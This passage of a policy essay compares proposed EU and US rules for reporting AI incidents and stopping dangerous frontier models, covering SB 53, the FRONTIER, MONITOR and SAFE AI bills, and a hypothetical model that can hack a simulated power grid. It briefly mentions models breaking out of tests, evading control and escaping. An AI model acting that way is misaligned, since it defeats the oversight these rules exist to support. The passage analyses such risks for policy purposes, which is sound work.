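| Also, failing to search costs as much as hiding | 1.1 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The heavier penalty for concealment gives a developer that already knows about a break-in a reason to report it, since hiding it would cost €20 million on average and reporting it €10 million. But a developer that doesn't know of one still does best by not searching, even after the regulator reduces the cost of a prompt report. Only the last rule makes searching worthwhile. The American chemical law had the same weakness, because it made companies report the dangers they knew about but seldom made them look for others.

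LawAI recommends a duty to search in its proposals for California, which would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to preserve the evidence for five years. An EU version would need to define a reasonable search. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and still missed a break-in, so a company could search in good faith and find nothing. Whistleblowers would make it riskier to hide a known incident, but they can't report one that nobody inside the company has noticed.

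The Commission could apply the first two measures under existing law. The 3% limit would allow a fine of €200 million for a company with annual turnover of about €6.7 billion. But the limit is the same for failing to report an incident as for the underlying breach, so the Commission would have to create the difference in penalties by being more lenient with companies that report. LawAI suggests a mild version, in which the AI Office would announce that it presumes good faith from developers that report all their incidents, and would focus on monitoring rather than sanctioning them.

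It also raises a stronger option, a safe harbour that protects companies from sanctions for what they report. If this cut the cost of a report to zero, searching and reporting would cost the developer in the example €0.5 million, compared with €0.8 million for not searching, so no duty to search would be necessary. In practice the cost wouldn't fall to zero, because customers and victims would still react. Full protection would also weaken the incentive to seal the tests properly. Under a compromise used in American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless they committed a crime or caused an accident.

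Confidential reporting would reduce the damage to a company's reputation, and a regulator could learn about incidents that a company would never announce. But other developers wouldn't hear about them. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had gone public, and might not have found its own break-ins if OpenAI had told only the Commission. The AI Office could promptly warn other developers about the type of failure without naming the company. It should also make sure that the developer tells the victims, who otherwise may not know to change their stolen passwords.

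## American rules and bills of 2026 on stopping a frontier model

No American statute requires a developer to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. Three states require developers to disclose how they manage the risks. The federal government asks for voluntary reviews, but in June 2026 it used its export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Members of Congress have since proposed several ways to stop a dangerous model, which differ most in who has to prove what.

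### What the states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

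The law puts a burden of production on developers but no burden of persuasion. A company could publish unclear test results and release the model the same day, as long as its framework allowed that. Two state bills would have gone further by prohibiting the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's governor vetoed one of them, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's legislature passed the other, the RAISE Act, in 2025 with the prohibition included, but the governor negotiated its removal before the act became law. The final version of RAISE, which takes effect in January 2027, is close to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a frontier law, SB 315. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill lists it with SB 53 and RAISE as closely related.

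The largest developers have published frameworks under SB 53, but it is less clear what these commit them to. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and that it didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex could. If a law only requires companies to follow their own frameworks, each company sets the default for uncertain cases when it writes its framework.

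CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published safety frameworks as an emerging consensus among regulators. It also notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models, which would have put the burden of persuasion on OpenAI.

### A voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day government review. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article by two members of Congress who were drafting a federal law, describes participation as voluntary. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump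 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Export controls gave the department a very light burden of proof, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. Officials didn't have to persuade a judge before acting, and Anthropic would have had little chance of getting one to weigh the evidence afterwards. A developer that knows this will probably treat a voluntary review as compulsory, but it can't tell what evidence would satisfy the reviewers. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

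*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI may find this easier than their competitors because they already have independent evaluators working in-house. A developer starting in early December would have less than four weeks to find an auditor and agree on what it may see. A developer can meet a requirement to hire an auditor even if it shows the auditor little.

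### How the July FRONTIER Act would stop a model

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Seven weeks later they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, a developer wouldn't need approval to release a model but would have to publish a report with its risk assessments by the time of release. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would also have to hire a licensed independent verifier.

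At least every six months, the verifier would assess whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large each is. This test is close to the B / (B + L) formula from section one. But a bad assessment wouldn't by itself keep a model off the market. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or intended to do, and the government would receive the verifier's opinion of that response. The bill leaves the question of when corrections become compulsory to later regulations.

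To stop a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to find that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will contribute to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property in one incident. The disaster must also involve help with weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The Secretary would therefore have to show that a serious risk exists now, but not that the disaster is likely, so a 5% chance could well be enough.

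The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment and justify it afterwards:

- A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
- The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
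- A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only by making a new finding on the current facts.

The Secretary would also run the hearing, or pick the officer who does, so the government would first be proving its case to one of its own officials. Developers could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. A federal court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. That standard is easier for the government to meet than the "substantial evidence" standard under which the EPA lost its asbestos ban.

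The bill deals less firmly with a developer that withholds evidence. Refusing the verifier access could cost a developer $1 million per violation per day. For one violation, that is about 22% of daily revenue for the smallest developers that need a verifier, which earn about $4.6 million a day, but only about 0.7% for a company that earns $137 million a day ($50 billion a year). The verifier would have to report any limits on its access, but the bill does not require the Secretary to treat those limits as a sign of danger. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Their frameworks would have to explain how they identify incidents, but the bill does not explicitly require developers to search old records for incidents.

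### The proposals side by side

By December, Congress had three main proposals before it. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October.

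| Proposal | Who must prove what | To whom | Standard | If nobody proves anything | Who pays for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary's own hearing, then a federal court | "Adequate evidence" at the hearing; in court, an order that isn't arbitrary | The developer can release it | The developer and its customers, while an order lasts |
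| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government, that a model is dangerous enough to block | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No binding federal safety standard | The developer can release it | The developer and its customers, if the government blocks the model |
| MONITOR Act | The developer, that its model deserves approval | The new regulator, with help from independent verifiers | The conditions for approval | The model stays unreleased | The developer and its customers, while they wait for approval |
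| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer, that its model meets safety standards; the Secretary, that a model is unacceptably dangerous | Government testers inside the company, and the Secretary | Standards that the government sets | Depends on how the standards treat unclear results | The developer and its customers, during tests |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | The government, that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Enough evidence to convince a judge | The developer can release it | The public, which bears the risk while the court decides |

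Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. The July bill would have overridden state laws on frontier developers' disclosures, audits and incident reports. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a September Senate draft also combined new federal rules, in this case a duty of care and a power to block models, with an override of state AI laws. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift.

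### One uncertain model under each proposal

Suppose a developer finishes a model that would be worth $5 billion to the developer and its customers over the next year. In tests, the model sometimes breaks into a simulated power company's network, but only when testers give it hints. Nobody knows whether real attackers could use it to break in without those hints. The testers estimate a 1% to 10% chance that the model would enable an attack costing $100 billion.

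By the formula in section one, releasing the model makes sense only if that chance is below 5 / 105, or 4.8%. Release gains about $4 billion on average if the chance is 1%, but loses $5.5 billion if it is 10%. The test results fit either conclusion, so the legal default matters a lot.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer could release the model unless the Secretary blocked it. The Secretary probably could block it, since a 5% chance of a $100 billion attack is arguably a material risk. But a Secretary who was reluctant to upset the industry could decide that the evidence was too weak. The outcome would depend less on the standard of proof than on whether one official wanted to act. Trahan's revised version would also let the developer release the model unless the government blocked it.

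Under MONITOR, the model would stay unreleased until the regulator approved it. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes an earlier bill with a similar approach, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would have kept advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria under an Energy Department programme. MONITOR would let officials approve the model with restrictions, but the developer would have to bring them evidence.

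The outcome under SAFE is harder to predict. Government testers would examine the model before the company released it or used it internally, and it would have to meet the government's standards. If a standard required testers to rule out the ability to attack a power grid, this model would fail. If it instead required that tests not demonstrate such an ability, the developer would argue that a model that needs hints had passed. Whoever writes the standards would therefore in effect choose the default. Most of SAFE's measures wouldn't apply for the first 18 months, though. During that time, the model would come out unless the Secretary used emergency powers, which would be available almost immediately.

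Anthropic's draft would almost certainly allow the model's release. The government would have to take inconclusive test results to a judge and argue that they showed an imminent catastrophic risk. By the time the judge ruled, attackers might have been using the model for weeks.

An emergency order could be worth its cost if someone uses the time to find out more. At the middle estimate of 5%, releasing the model immediately loses $0.25 billion on average, and never releasing it is worth nothing. A 45-day stop costs about $0.6 billion of the year's benefits. If tests during those 45 days settled the question, the developer could release the model only if it was safe, which is worth 0.95 × (5 − 0.6), or about $4.2 billion on average. If the tests settled nothing, the developer would face the same decision with 45 fewer days of benefit.

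The July FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to run tests while an order is in force. But each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary could include a better test among them, which would shift the burden of production to the developer. The Secretary would bear the burden of persuasion again every 90 days, because each renewal needs a new finding.

An order to stop a model also does little good if the developer can't carry it out. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a separate July bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

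### The case for permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, popularised the term "permissionless innovation" for the view that people should be free to try a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that the technology will cause serious harm. On this view, society should deal with most problems as they appear.

Its supporters argue that the public blames officials for disasters they allowed but rarely for benefits they prevented, so officials who can refuse will do so too often. They add that nobody can foresee everything a general-purpose technology is good for, and that much of the evidence comes only from use, as it did with Waymo's cars. Refusal also carries risks, as Sunstein pointed out. Until the power company can use the imagined model to find and fix the flaws in its network, somebody else's model could exploit them.

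Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, drafted a federal statute in 2025 that comes fairly close to this position. It would have required the largest developers to publish their safety plans, but not to get permission for their work. States would have had to hold off on several kinds of AI law for three years.

This approach suits mistakes that people can reverse. Anthropic could withdraw two models in June because its customers use them through servers and don't hold copies. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Switching off the model, however quickly, wouldn't undo the imagined attack either. Permissionless innovation is therefore a good default for the purchasing agent with a cap on its payments, but not for a model that might help attackers shut down a power grid.

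### Capture and limited powers

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear. The worry is that large companies welcome rules they can afford and their competitors can't. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million.

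The July FRONTIER Act gives this charge little support. Only the largest developers would have to hire a verifier, and only companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would have to publish a framework. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That protects start-ups, but it could also exempt a small company that learned to build a dangerous model cheaply.

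Companies can also use their influence to make rules too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this happened with Anthropic's draft bill, which "reads like Anthropic's business interests winning out". Hashim calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that the proposal would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would effectively leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. The department would have to convince a court, whereas in June it simply used export controls. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

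A reasonable argument for limiting the government's powers is that an official who can halt a company's main product without showing anyone the evidence can use that power to punish the company for something else. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this because in early 2026 the Defense Department moved to label it a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military uses of its models.

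The July FRONTIER Act also addresses that worry. It would let federal officials, including the President, restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's procedure. If the June withdrawal had rested on that ground, the Secretary would have had to hold a hearing on request and produce the evidence. In an emergency, it makes more sense to act first and justify the decision within weeks than to go to court first. The protection would be more convincing if someone independent of the Secretary ran the hearing.

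### Binding standards and the people to apply them

Safety groups wanted more than this from the start. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one group complained the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, responded to the July bill with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The June draft also had critics who disagreed with each other. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it.

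The argument for binding standards is that company frameworks and emergency powers both depend on somebody's goodwill. A company can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its commitment to stop training, and an official may be unwilling to use an emergency power. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before the most powerful systems go into wide use.

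The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which favours licensed verifiers, concedes that people "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe", but argues that a market for verifiers would attract money and talent to the problem. In Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that also supports licensed verifiers, warns against trying to write perfect rules and freezing them in place.

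This is a good argument against putting one test into a statute. It is a weaker argument for releasing models until the science improves, because the same ignorance makes it hard for the Secretary to prove that a model is dangerous. SAFE partly avoids the problem. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require a set level of human oversight and limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or how many resources go into them. An inspector can check how much computing power a company used without knowing how to prove that a model is safe.

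Any compulsory review also needs enough reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for testing before release because such a requirement can constrain developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to test. If five leading developers each released six models a year and one team needed four weeks per model, the team could review 13 of the 30. The other 17 would go out unreviewed if the default were release, as it was for medicines before 1962, or wait in a queue if approval were required, as it has been for medicines since. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

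SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. If an escaped agent broke into a company's systems, the company could then claim compensation, which it can't do under the EU's product rules. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes another House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. The July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, protects licensed verifiers from almost all such lawsuits. A victim could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than civil courts normally use.

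### Asking a court to stop everyone

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

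Here the people who want to stop development bear the burden of persuasion. They don't have the companies' test results, although they could ask the court to order disclosure if the case gets far enough. The leaders' warnings help them, because companies can't easily dismiss their own chief executives as alarmists, but warnings that something might happen are far from proving that it will.

The plaintiffs may not need to prove that an attack will happen. Some California courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness. Under that test, plaintiffs suing over the imagined model would have to convince the judge that the chance of an attack was more than about 5%, not that an attack was more likely than not. They would still need evidence for that figure, and the companies would produce experts who put it at 1%.

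A trial could take years, and the companies would release many more models in that time, so the plaintiffs would have to seek a temporary order to stop them sooner. Judges consider how likely the plaintiffs are to win and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. They also normally require the plaintiffs to post a bond, which compensates the defendants if the order was a mistake. A realistic bond for halting five of the world's largest AI developers would be billions of dollars, far more than a group of nonprofits could raise, though judges can sometimes reduce or waive the bond.
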